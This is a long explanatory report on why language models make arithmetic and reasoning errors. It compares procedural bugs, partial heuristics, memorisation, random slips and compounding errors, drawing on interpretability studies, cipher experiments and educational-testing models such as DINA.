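GPT-J misses 19.5% of these sums. When it gives a wrong number, that number is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. An answer that is 10 too low looks like a forgotten carry, which would be a procedural bug. If forgotten carries were the cause, these errors should be more common when the units digits add up to 10 or more, since only those sums have a carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference and rejected the explanation.

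They trace the errors to the last stage instead. The scores that GPT-J gives to possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so if 85 scores highly, 75 and 95 do too. The scores also tend to decline as the answers get larger, which would explain why wrong answers are more often too low than too high. On this account, a general method followed by an imprecise reading produces errors of exactly 10. But a heuristic ensemble could produce the same errors if its rules for the last digit were reliable and its rules for the size of the answer were not. The pattern is evidence against a forgotten carry, but it does not show which of the other two accounts is right.

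### From a circuit to a particular error

Even if the circuit does consist of partial rules, a given wrong answer may not have come from them. Nikankin and colleagues identified the circuit using only problems that the model had solved, to keep out unrelated parts. Their experiments with switched-off neurons also used solved problems, so they show that removing the rules causes errors, not that the model's ordinary errors come from the rules. An error could start earlier. For example, if an attention component passed on 236 in place of 226, the model would answer 168 even if every rule worked perfectly.

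An experiment on failed problems can get closer to the cause of an error. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as bare symbols, as Python code and as word problems. Of 2,520 multiplications, Llama 3 8B solved 75% as symbols, 97% as code and 65% as word problems. Yet the three forms shared many of the most important neurons, and keeping only the shared neurons in the late layers preserved most of the model's performance.

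Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that a model had solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong in symbols. They copied the activations of the shared neurons, about 50 per layer, from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the multiplications. Copying the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. The researchers conclude that the model uses the same circuit for all three forms and that the circuit is in the wrong state when the model fails.

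This result rules out one simple explanation of these errors, that the rules have a gap for a particular pair of numbers, because the model should then miss that pair in every form. However, the experiment does not show where the failure began. The successful run had already reached the right answer, and the copied neurons include those that promote it, so copying them could repair an error that arose anywhere earlier in the network. The rule labels are also less stable than the neurons. Only 31% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same families of rules in all three forms.

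A circuit description would explain errors better if it could predict which new problems the model will get wrong and what answers it will give. The case for one wrong rule comes closer to meeting this standard.

### One wrong rule: looking one digit ahead

People add from right to left, so that each carry is ready when they need it. A language model that answers directly writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to work out whether the hundreds receive a carry before it writes anything. In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens digits, 4 and 5, add up to 9, so the hundreds receive a carry only because the units produce one (7 + 5 = 12).

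Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models adding k numbers look only one column ahead. To write a digit, the model adds up the digits in its own column and estimates the carry from the next column to the right, ignoring everything further right. Let t be the sum of the digits in that next column, and let m be the largest carry that could enter it, which they set at 9k/10, rounded down. The carry out of that column is t/10 or (t + m)/10, each rounded down. If the two values agree, the carry is certain. If they differ, the rule is to pick one at random.

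For the sum 147 + 245 + 312 + 104 = 808, k is 4 and m is 3. The rule works as follows:

1. The hundreds digits add up to 7 and the tens digits to 9. The carry into the hundreds is 9/10 or 12/10, rounded down, so it could be 0 or 1. The rule writes 7 or 8 with equal probability.
2. The units digits add up to 18, and nothing can carry into the units, so they send exactly 1 to the tens. The tens column comes to 10, and the rule writes 0.
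3. The units digit of the answer is 8.

The answer is 808 half the time and 708 the other half. (Taken literally, the formula would also allow a carry into the units and leave the tens digit uncertain, but Baeumel and colleagues use it to predict only the first digit.) A wrong answer is therefore exactly 100 too low, and the observer knows in advance that this sum may come out wrong.

With two numbers, m is 1 and the rule is uncertain only when the next column adds up to 9. Baeumel and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two small open models that write one digit per token. They wrote 100 three-digit sums for each of five cases and recorded how often the first digit was right.

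| Case | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens add up to less than 9, no carry from units | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% |
| Tens add up to less than 9, carry from units | 236 + 125 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 10 or more | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% |
| Tens add up to 9, no carry from units | 256 + 142 | 71% | 86% |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 81% |

Almost all the errors are in the two cases that the rule marks as uncertain. A general tendency to make more errors on longer tasks, such as Raju and Netrapalli describe, would not explain this, because all five cases have the same length. Llama 3, which writes three digits per token, had no trouble with any of the five. But it showed the same weakness on six-digit sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where a carry has to pass through a column that adds to 9 in the part of the answer the model has not yet written.

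However, the models do better than the rule. A random choice would be right half the time, but the models were right 71–86% of the time. Some information about the units must therefore reach the first digit, because without it the models would do no better than chance across the last two cases combined.

This complicates the close match that Baeumel and colleagues report for overall accuracy in adding two numbers. They predict an accuracy of 18.5/19, or 97.4%, by treating the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. Without an example in the prompt, Gemma reached 97.1% and Mistral 94.6%. But ten of the hundred possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so with random digits the rule would be uncertain in 10% of sums, not 5%, and its accuracy would be 95%. The calculation underestimates how often these difficult sums occur, but its assumption of a random choice overestimates how often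 the models fail on them, so the two errors largely cancel.

Adding more numbers allows larger carries, so the rule is uncertain more often. Its predicted accuracy for the first digit falls to 88% for four numbers, 77% for six and 54% for eleven. When the prompt included one solved example, both models' accuracy followed this decline fairly closely, though it was lower than predicted for sums of eight or more numbers. Without an example, the models generally did worse than the rule predicts.

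The random choice is a separate assumption from the short lookahead, and it matters more here. In 147 + 245 + 312 + 104, the tens add up to 9, so any carry from the units makes them carry too. Four random digits add up to 10 or more about 93% of the time, so a solver who saw only the tens column but knew how likely a carry was would write 8 and usually be right. With four numbers, always choosing the likelier carry would get the first digit right about 95% of the time, compared with 85% for a random choice. The one-digit lookahead explains the decline only with the added assumption that models guess badly.

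The rule also leaves most failures on longer sums unexplained. With four random numbers, applying it usually takes two guesses, one for the thousands and one for the hundreds, so about 72% of answers would be correct. Without an example in the prompt, Mistral got 42% of the answers right and Gemma 38%. With six numbers, the rule would still produce the right answer more than half the time, but Mistral got about 5% right and Gemma 2%. For the longest sums, Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few such problems in training. They did not test larger models, or whether practice on sums that need a longer lookahead would remove the weakness.

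## The view that one network mixes procedures, memory and noise

The one-digit lookahead rule predicts which short sums Mistral and Gemma will miss, but most of their failures on longer sums must have another cause. A network trained on a lot of text could have learned an unreliable general method, a stock of remembered answers and a preference for likely text, and could use all three in one answer. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) make the fullest case for such a mixture in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. These models are now old, so the pattern of their errors matters more than the frequency.

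### A task whose hardest version is also the most common

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW, and moving each letter back three places recovers the word.

In most tasks the easy versions are also the common ones, so a model's better performance on them could come from reasoning or memory. Shift ciphers separate difficulty from frequency. A shift of 20 can be decoded by going back 20 places or forward 6, so a shift of n takes at least min(n, 26 − n) steps. The hardest shift is therefore 13, which is also by far the most common online because forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. The probability of the answer can vary independently of the shift's difficulty and frequency, since any string of letters can be the hidden message.

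Prabhakar and colleagues made seven-letter strings by joining a three-letter token to a four-letter one. They used GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how probable each string was as a word, and sorted the strings by probability into five groups, from ordinary words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They then asked GPT-4, at temperature 0, to decode 100 strings from each group at each of the 25 possible shifts. The prompt included one example solved letter by letter.

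The researchers considered four ways in which a model might do this, each with its own accuracy curve.

| Hypothesis | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Symbolic reasoning: exact rules | 100% at every shift |
| Noisy reasoning: each step can go wrong | Falls as the steps increase; lowest at 13 if the model can go either way |
| Memorisation: only familiar ciphers work | High at shifts that are common online, above all 13 |
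| Probabilistic reasoning: likely outputs win | Higher for probable answers than for improbable ones |

A model could combine several of these, and GPT-4 appeared to. Its accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered between 20 and 25, as expected from noisy reasoning that can shift letters in either direction. Its accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13, as expected from memorisation. At that shift, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable strings but only 26% of the least probable. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

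### The regression

To test these effects together, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of factors into a probability. If P is the probability that GPT-4 decodes a string correctly, then

log(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁·(input probability) + b₂·(answer probability) + b₃·(shift frequency) + b₄·n + b₅·min(n, 26 − n).

Both probabilities enter as logarithms. The shift frequency comes from a count of ciphers in a large collection of web text, used in place of GPT-4's unpublished training data. The term in n allows for a model that always works backwards, and the last term allows for one that works in whichever direction is shorter. Every factor except the probability of the encoded input had a statistically significant effect, with p-values below 10^(−15).

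These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because each string appears at all 25 shifts and so the 12,500 attempts are not independent. The regression also describes GPT-4's accuracy without showing how the model produced any one answer. The same regression weights could arise if GPT-4 remembered some answers and worked out others, or if memory and calculation both influenced every answer.

GPT-4 could do the arithmetic. When the researchers replaced the letters with numbers and gave it the formula for undoing the shift, it was nearly perfect at all shifts, and most of its errors were unfinished answers. With letters it averaged 32%. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that a model reasoning by exact rules would have solved both versions. But the formula replaces up to 13 steps along the alphabet with one subtraction, so the number task also uses an easier method. A third prompt allows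 a closer comparison because it kept the letters but gave the position of each one in the alphabet and used the same formula. GPT-4 did better with this prompt than with the letter-by-letter one, but was still far from perfect, and the jump at a shift of 13 remained.

### Confusing two directions

Prabhakar and colleagues worked out the shift implied by each letter GPT-4 wrote for shifts of 20 to 23. The implied shifts had two peaks, one at the right value n and the other at 26 − n. If the fall in accuracy were due only to random noise, the wrong letters should instead be spread over the alphabet.

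The second peak appears when GPT-4 mixes up two correct ways to decode a letter. With a shift of 20, A becomes U, and GPT-4 could get back to A by going back 20 places or forward 6. If it goes back 6 instead, it writes O. Someone who knows the shift can predict this wrong letter, so part of what the regression treats as noise is closer to a procedural bug that appears on only some attempts.

This confusion could also explain part of the jump at 13. Going forward 13 places and going back 13 places lead to the same letter, so a model that mixes up the directions still gives the right letter at that shift. At 12 or 14, the same mistake gives a letter two places away from the right one. Part of the jump could therefore come from the structure of the alphabet rather than from memory of the cipher. Comparing the wrong letters at shifts 12 and 14 would show how much of the jump this explains.

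### Right answers after wrong letters

GPT-4's final answer sometimes did not match the letters it had just written, and these cases are better evidence for memory. The table shows how many there were in each set of 100 attempts.

| Answer and shift | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable word, shift 4 | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
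| Probable word, shift 13 | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| Nonsense string, shift 4 | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| Nonsense string, shift 13 | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

At shift 13, GPT-4 got all seven letters right in 16 attempts for probable words and in 16 for nonsense. It carried out the written steps equally well in both cases, so the whole difference between 70% and 26% accuracy arises when it puts the letters together. Its preference for likely text makes one wrong letter easy to repair in a word like "mariner", but it sometimes leads GPT-4 to replace a correctly decoded nonsense string with something more like a word. Prabhakar and colleagues report that, over all shifts, joining the letters would usually have been more accurate than GPT-4's final answer. For probable words at these two shifts, however, the final answer was more accurate.

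Knowledge of English cannot help GPT-4 correct a nonsense string such as "xcbrouw". Yet GPT-4 gave the right nonsense string after writing at least one wrong letter 19 times at shift 13, but only once at shift 4. A confusion of directions cannot explain this difference, because the final answers were right and only the intermediate letters were wrong. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 has a second route for the common cipher, directly from the coded message to the answer, and weighs it against the written letters. The number of cases is small, but the difference is harder to explain without memory than the jump at shift 13.

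GPT-4 needed to write out the letters. When the researchers told it to think of each letter but write an asterisk instead, its accuracy fell to about the level it reached without any steps, which was zero for most shifts. Errors in the solved example made little difference. GPT-4 did about as well when the prompt described a shift of 13 but the example used 14, so it probably took its method from training and used the example only as a format.

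### How far the pattern extends

Later the same year, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested a preview of OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to write long chains of thought. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 equally well on the most probable answers, but did better at 13 on less probable ones. Confusing the direction of the shift, which is harmless at 13, could contribute to that gap too. Answer probability also affected o1's accuracy when it reversed lists of words and decoded Pig Latin.

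o1 also did better at sorting words alphabetically than in reverse, but only when all the words began with the same letter. On easier lists its accuracy was close to 100% in both directions, so there was no room for a difference. A model can therefore look free of such effects simply because the test is too easy.

Linking individual errors to the training text requires a model whose training data is public, so Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used OLMo 2 in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*. For each token in a chain of thought, they took the model's 20 most likely candidates and checked whether their probabilities rose with how often each candidate followed the preceding words in the training text. In one example, the model counted "pitanga" in a list of fruit and wrongly wrote that it appeared 5 times. "Appearing 5" is a frequent phrase in the training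 data.

Li and colleagues compared this local influence with two others, from words in the question and from earlier parts of the answer. Local influence was the strongest of the three for up to 67% of wrong tokens. This does not mean that memory caused two-thirds of the errors, because one of the three must always rank first, and even meaningless scores would rank each first about a third of the time. Li and colleagues also compared common and rare inputs, but their comparison does not separate rarity from difficulty, a problem that shift ciphers avoid. OLMo 2 solved 82% of a set of school word problems but only 26% after the researchers lengthened the numbers, turned them into decimals or rewrote them in binary, which made the problems both rarer and harder.

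Memory and a general procedure can also share parts of a network. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained small language models on four-digit additions, some with wrong answers. The models memorised the wrong answers and could still add numbers they had not seen. Even when a model gave a memorised wrong answer, it was still running its general method, and the error arose when some neurons in the later layers altered the result.

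### Slips and guesses in educational testing

Researchers in educational testing had already built statistical models in which pupils follow rules imperfectly. Kikumi Tatsuoka, who studied pupils' errors at the University of Illinois, found that searching for one exact bug did not work well. According to *Kikumi Tatsuoka*, a profile by Teachers College, Columbia University, she noticed that students sometimes change their rules for no reason. *A Probabilistic Model for Diagnosing Misconceptions By The Pattern Classification Approach* (Tatsuoka, 1985) kept the idea of wrong rules but allowed answers to vary around them, and applied this to subtraction with negative numbers. *Bug Distribution and Statistical Pattern Classification* (Tatsuoka and Tatsuoka, 1987) used a "bug distribution" to describe that variation, and assigned each pupil to the most plausible state of knowledge by a rule that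 minimises the expected number of wrong diagnoses.

A simpler model makes the two kinds of noise explicit. Its name is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate", and de la Torre (2009), in *DINA Model and Parameter Estimation*, gives a step-by-step account. A test designer first lists the skills that each problem requires. Let η be 1 if a pupil has all of them and 0 if any is missing. The probability of a right answer is then

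P = (1 − s)^η · g^(1 − η).

A pupil with all the skills a problem requires answers it correctly unless they slip, which happens with probability s. A pupil who lacks any of those skills can succeed only by guessing, with probability g. Each problem has its own s and g. To find the skills that best fit a pupil's test, the model takes each possible set of skills, works out the probability P of a right answer to each problem, and multiplies together P for every right answer and 1 − P for every wrong one.

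De la Torre applied the model to 2,144 middle-school pupils who had attempted 15 fraction problems. To work out 7 3/5 − 4/5, a pupil needs three skills: subtracting simple fractions, separating the whole number from the fraction, and borrowing from the whole number. Pupils with all three got the answer right 87% of the time, so the slip probability for that problem is 13%.

The guess and slip parameters cover more than their names suggest. De la Torre warns that a "guess" includes any method that the designer did not list, so a pupil who solves the problem systematically in another way will appear to be guessing. The slip parameter also covers a pupil who has the skills but misremembers 13 − 8.

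For GPT-4's cipher answers, suppose that writing all seven letters correctly counts as having the required skill, and producing the final answer is the test. GPT-4 then "guesses" correctly in 55 of 84 cases (65%) for probable words at shift 13, but in only 1 in 79 for nonsense at shift 4. The slip rate ranges from 1 in 16 to 14 in 21. Random guesses and random slips would not depend so strongly on the word and the shift. The guess and slip parameters measure how often the listed procedure fails to predict the result, but they don't identify the cause.

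The level at which a model places slips also matters. According to *Model Evaluation and Multiple Strategies in Cognitive Diagnosis*, such models differ mainly in whether slips and guesses happen once per problem, as in DINA, or at each subtask. In the second case, errors are automatically more common on longer problems.

### Comparing two procedures on the same answers

DINA scores answers only as right or wrong. Comparing the actual answers with those each procedure predicts can separate slips from bugs much more sharply. Suppose a solver gives its procedure's answer with probability 0.9, and otherwise gives one of the 99 other numbers from 0 to 99, all equally likely. Each of those other numbers then has a probability of 0.1/99, or 1 in 990. An answer is therefore 0.9 × 990 = 891 times as likely under a procedure that predicts it as under one that does not.

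In the subtraction example at the start of the report, the consistent solver answered 43, 55, 33, 45, 56 and 52. The smaller-from-larger bug predicts all six answers, which gives the page a probability of 0.9⁶, or 0.53. The correct procedure predicts only three, which gives the page a probability of 0.9³ × (1/990)³, or 7.5 × 10^(−10). The page is therefore 891³, or about 700 million, times more probable under the bug than under the correct procedure.

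The careless solver answered 43, 45, 34, 35, 54 and 51. The correct procedure again predicts three of these answers, but smaller-from-larger predicts only the 43. The answers are therefore 891², or about 800,000, times more likely under correct subtraction with slips than under smaller-from-larger with slips.

Most of the evidence on the first page comes from the values of the three wrong answers. The pattern of right and wrong answers alone favors the bug by a factor of about 1,000, and the wrong values multiply that by about 700,000.

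These figures depend on the assumed slips, and more on their kind than on their rate. A slip rate of 50%, the most favourable to the correct procedure on the first page, still leaves the bug 33 million times ahead. But forgetting to reduce a digit after borrowing is a natural slip, and it gives the same 55 and 45 as the bug. If half of all slips on borrowing problems were of this kind, the bug's lead would fall from 700 million to about 570,000. That is still overwhelming, but allowing for many kinds of natural slip could reduce the lead much further on other pages.

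### A rule for every mistake

The comparison depends on which candidates are listed, and anyone can add candidates after seeing the answers. For example, a solver might believe that 4 − 1 = 4 and 7 − 5 = 1, and never reduce a 9 after borrowing from it. These rules give 34 for 64 − 31, 51 for 87 − 35 and 54 for 90 − 46, which are the answers the careless solver wrote. They fail on 52 − 17, where 4 − 1 occurs in the tens column and she got it right, but the observer can fix this by restricting the first rule to the units column. The rules then predict all six answers and beat correct subtraction with slips by a factor of 700 million.

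The invented rules fit the errors because they include one exception for each error. For new problems, they predict 44 for 94 − 51, 41 for 67 − 25 and 56 for 93 − 47. If the careless solver gives the right answers, 43, 42 and 46, the correct procedure makes those answers 700 million times more likely than the invented rules do. If she writes 44, 41 and 56, the rules were real and her procedure has several faulty parts. The observer must settle on the rules before looking at the new answers, because otherwise the rules can be changed to fit them.

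Another safeguard is to penalize each candidate for the length of the list it came from. A catalogue of every possible set of answers to these six problems has 100⁶ entries, or a trillion. If all entries are equally likely beforehand, the catalogue gives every page of answers a probability of one in a trillion. Correct subtraction with slips gives the careless solver's page a probability 750 times higher, so it is a better explanation than the full catalogue, even though one of the catalogue's entries fits perfectly.

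A real bug keeps a large lead after this correction. The 76 subtraction bugs that VanLehn counted, together with all pairs of them, make 2,926 candidates. Dividing smaller-from-larger's lead of 700 million by 2,926 still leaves it about 240,000 times ahead of the correct procedure on the first page. But a combination of bugs that explains only one more answer than the correct procedure has a lead of 891, which the same division reduces to less than 1. Chance matches are also a danger when a researcher sorts a network's neurons into rules from a list drawn up by inspecting the neurons, or chooses from hundreds of possible input features the ones that match the network's failures.

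### Switching between procedures

Errors can also look scattered when a solver alternates between two stable procedures, as pupils do in bug migration. The likelihood comparison can include switching as a third candidate. Suppose a pupil gets the three non-borrowing problems right but answers 55 for 73 − 28, 35 for 52 − 17 and 56 for 90 − 46. The first and last answers come from the smaller-from-larger bug, and the second is correct. A solver who chose between the two procedures at random for each borrowing problem would produce these answers about 110 times more often than a solver who always used the bug, and about 100,000 times more often than one who subtracted correctly with slips. A solver who always used the bug would produce the consistent solver's answers 8 times more often than a switcher, who would seldom use the bug on all three borrowing problems.

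Researchers can look directly for a switch between procedures in a network. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, 1,000 addition problems for each of the 64 combinations of number lengths from one to eight digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, but it was higher when the longer number came first, and it fell more slowly when one number had a single digit. They used this pattern to propose three classes of problem: numbers of equal length, sums with a single-digit number, and all the rest.

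They then used activation patching on each combination to measure how much each *attention head*, one of the separate attention units in a layer, contributed to the right answer. The maps of important heads were similar within a class and quite different between classes. For numbers of equal length, most of the important heads were in layers 14 to 17. For single-digit sums, influence peaked once in the early layers and again in the later ones, and for the remaining sums it was spread over the whole network. Sun and colleagues call a change from one map to another an "algorithmic phase transition".

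Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, repeated the analysis on the same model with a finer map that covered the connections between parts, and found about five groups. Accuracy dropped steeply between neighbouring combinations in different groups, such as six digits plus six digits and six digits plus seven digits. Within a group it declined smoothly, and a formula based on the number of repeated sub-steps and their error rates fit the decline. A noise model would fit the errors of a network like this within each group but fail at the boundaries, which is the pattern that Raju and Netrapalli suspected in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

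The number of groups depends on how similar two maps must be to count as equivalent. Sun required a correlation of at least 0.6 between their rankings of the connections. At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 combinations form one group, and as the threshold approaches 1, each combination becomes its own group. The maps also show which parts the network uses, and different parts can carry out the same procedure. For example, to line up the columns of two numbers, a network must fetch digits from distances that depend on the numbers' lengths. It could use different attention heads for different distances but add the digits in the same way each time. The earlier study patched only attention heads, on the assumption that neurons mainly retrieve facts, but Nikankin and colleagues found that neurons do most of the arithmetic in the models they examined.

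The switch in Gemma depends on the lengths of the numbers, so sorting the errors by length would reveal it. Only a switch triggered by something less visible would make the errors look random. When a model writes out its reasoning, a change of method can be visible in the text. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) searched the chains of thought of DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o for places where the model both announced a change of approach and made one. These changes were rare, occurring in 1.5% to 3.1% of GPT-4o's attempts at one kind of puzzle. Answers that contained one were usually less accurate, but harder problems might cause both the change and the failure, so this does not show that switching did any harm.

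## What the number of steps shows

A solver that knows the right procedure but sometimes slips should fail more often on longer problems. An observer can check this by counting right answers on problems of different lengths, without looking inside the network or studying the wrong answers. But solvers with different faults also fail more often on longer problems, and some produce exactly the same curve of accuracy against length.

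### Independent errors

Suppose a procedure needs n steps. Each step goes wrong with probability p, regardless of what happened at the other steps, and one wrong step spoils the answer. The solver gets the first step right with probability 1 − p, the first two with probability (1 − p)², and all n with probability

accuracy = (1 − p)^n.

If each step independently has a probability p = 0.02 of going wrong, accuracy is 82% at 10 steps, 36% at 50 and 13% at 100. For n steps, log(accuracy) = n · log(1 − p), so on a logarithmic scale accuracy falls in a straight line from 100% at zero steps. The slope is log(1 − p), from which p can be calculated.

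The model also gives the probability that the first mistake comes at step k. The solver must get k − 1 steps right and then one wrong, so the probability is (1 − p)^(k−1) · p, which is the geometric distribution. With p = 0.02, the first mistake comes at step 50 on average, but about half the time it comes by step 35, and the most likely place for it is step 1. The next step fails with probability 2% whether the solver has just started or has already completed 500 steps.

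Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to show that the longest task a model completes with probability s has ln(s) / ln(1 − p) steps. A model with 99% accuracy per step completes 69 steps half of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy completes 693. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. Sinha and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration, and their experiments show that real models depart from it.

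### The same curve without any slips

Suppose a solver adds column by column and never slips, but has learned that 7 + 8 is 14, in either order. Two of the hundred possible pairs of digits trigger the error, so a random column avoids it with probability 0.98, and the solver gets a random sum of n columns right with probability 0.98^n. The careless solver with p = 0.02 has the same accuracy curve, and its first wrong column follows the same geometric distribution.

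The same argument applies to a heuristic ensemble. Suppose its rules cover a fraction k of the patterns that can occur in a column and fail on the others. If the columns are independent, the ensemble solves a random n-column problem with probability k^n. This is the independent-error formula, (1 − p)^n, with k in place of 1 − p.

A wrong procedure can make accuracy fall with the number of steps in nearly the same way as random slips do. Consider a solver that subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column. It is right only when no column needs borrowing, and in a random column the top digit is at least as large as the bottom one 55% of the time. With random numbers and the larger one on top, this solver gets 60% of two-digit subtractions right, 18% of four-digit ones and about 5.5% of six-digit ones. Each extra column cuts its accuracy by about 45%, although it never slips and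 all its errors have the same cause.

In these three cases, chance comes from which problems are drawn, whereas the careless solver can get the same problem right one time and wrong the next. An accuracy curve averages over both kinds of chance, so it cannot separate them. Testing a million sums of each length would measure the 0.98 more precisely but would not show which kind of solver produced it. The solvers can be told apart only on chosen problems. For example, on 50-column sums that never put a 7 with an 8, the solver with the wrong fact is always right, while the careless solver is still right only 36% of the time.

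### Problems of unequal difficulty

Most sets of problems include some that are harder than others. The table compares two sets. In one, every step fails with probability 2.75%. The mixed set has the same average, but steps fail with probability 0.5% in half of its problems and 5% in the other half.

| Steps | All problems alike | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 77% |
| 50 | 25% | 43% |
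| 100 | 6% | 31% |
| 200 | 0.4% | 18% |

On a logarithmic scale, the mixed curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, because the hard problems fail early and those that remain are mostly easy. Among problems still correct after 50 steps, the next step fails only about 0.9% of the time. The solver appears to improve with practice, although its error rate on each problem never changes. Averaging over several models has the same effect, because the weak ones fail first.

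A curve falls faster than a straight line when later steps are harder than earlier ones. Later steps may be harder because there is more text to keep track of or because the numbers have grown.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Mistakes might also make further mistakes more likely. An observer can detect this by scoring steps one at a time, but not by counting only the answers in which every step is right. Suppose a solver fails 1% of steps as long as everything so far is right, and 10% of steps after its first mistake. The chance that a given step is wrong rises from 1% at the start to 4.5% at step 50 and 6.7% at step 100. But the probability of getting through n steps without any mistake is still 0.99^n, because the higher rate applies only to answers that already contain a mistake.

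Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning. They gave a model a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model changed its own previous total by the right amount, so a mistake in one turn did not count against later turns.

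Most of the tested models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best of them, with 32 billion weights, the chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to cause this. The first turn is an easy comparison, though, because it only adds a number to zero. The total also tends to grow, typically to several hundred after 100 turns, so later additions are somewhat harder.

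A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing the same turn under different histories. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, with a chosen fraction of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell steadily as that fraction rose. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but wrong answers lowered their accuracy too. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text also continues a pattern of mistakes.

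Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that write a chain of thought before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In the chains the researchers inspected, these models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Removing the history also reduced the effect in models that answer directly.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) reports a similar dependence within single long answers. The study gave more than 50 models tasks whose answers are lists of items, such as the entries of a matrix. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, later items were right only about half the time. This alone does not show that early errors cause later ones, because a hard problem or a weak model would produce both.

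Amit and colleagues tested how earlier errors affect later ones, using a task that replaces each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T, C with G). Each replacement is independent of the others, so one wrong letter gives no logical reason for another. They corrupted correct letters in a model's answer or repaired wrong ones, then had the model write a later letter again. Corrupting earlier letters lowered the model's accuracy more than repairing them raised it. Errors throughout the earlier answer affected accuracy about twice as much as errors in the last ten letters. The length of the answer had a separate effect, which reached 95% of its full size after about 67 letters. They estimated this effect statistically, without varying the length experimentally.

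Their scoring may exaggerate how long a run of errors usually is. They compare each item with the correct item at the same position, so after a single omitted letter the rest of the answer is shifted and matches only by chance, which makes one slip look like a long run of errors. They report that realigning the answers changes the results on some tasks.

These interventions are evidence against the errors being independent slips in a correct procedure. Under the rule for pairing letters, an earlier wrong letter has no bearing on the next one, so a model that is influenced by it is doing something besides applying the rule. A plausible explanation is the preference for likely text that Prabhakar and colleagues found in GPT-4's cipher answers. But self-conditioning only explains how errors multiply after the first one, which may still be a slip.

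Small inaccuracies can also build up before any step is visibly wrong. In *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) derive a bound on the final error from how strongly each step responds to changes in earlier ones. In the simplest case, where every step multiplies an earlier inaccuracy by the same factor, a factor of 1.1 makes it grow 117-fold over 50 steps, and a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to half a percent of its original size. On graph problems with up to six steps, both the bound and the measured loss grew quickly in small language models. The bound describes the worst case, though, and was about eight times the measured effect for one model and at least 100,000 times for two others.

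### Carrying out simple programs

In *L0-Reasoning Bench*, Sun, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) tested how well 20 models execute short, randomly generated Python functions. The functions use only simple operations, such as adding, testing for equality, changing a list and repeating a loop. The model receives four worked examples for the same function and must then write a trace for a new input. The trace lists each line as the program reaches it, with the new value of any variable that changes. A trace counts as correct only if it has no errors.

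All the models did worse on longer traces. Even QwQ-32B, a Qwen model that writes a long chain of thought, fell from over 95% on the shortest group to 82% on the longest. The results for Llama 3.1 70B, which answered directly, can be used to test the independent-error model. For each group, the last column of the table shows the constant error rate per step that would produce the change in accuracy from the previous group. The first group is compared with 100% accuracy at zero steps.

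| Average steps | Traces entirely right | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 58.2% | 4.1% |
| 80 | 40.4% | 0.54% |
| 164 | 36.3% | 0.13% |
| 246 | 34.6% | 0.06% |

If errors were independent, the implied error rate per step would be the same in every row, but it falls by a factor of about 70. If the first row's rate applied to all traces, only about 4% of 80-step traces would be correct. Most of Llama's failures therefore have little to do with the number of steps. The programs probably differ in difficulty, and long traces usually come from loops, which repeat the same few lines. A procedural bug, such as misunderstanding one kind of line, would also make a model fail on short and long traces alike.

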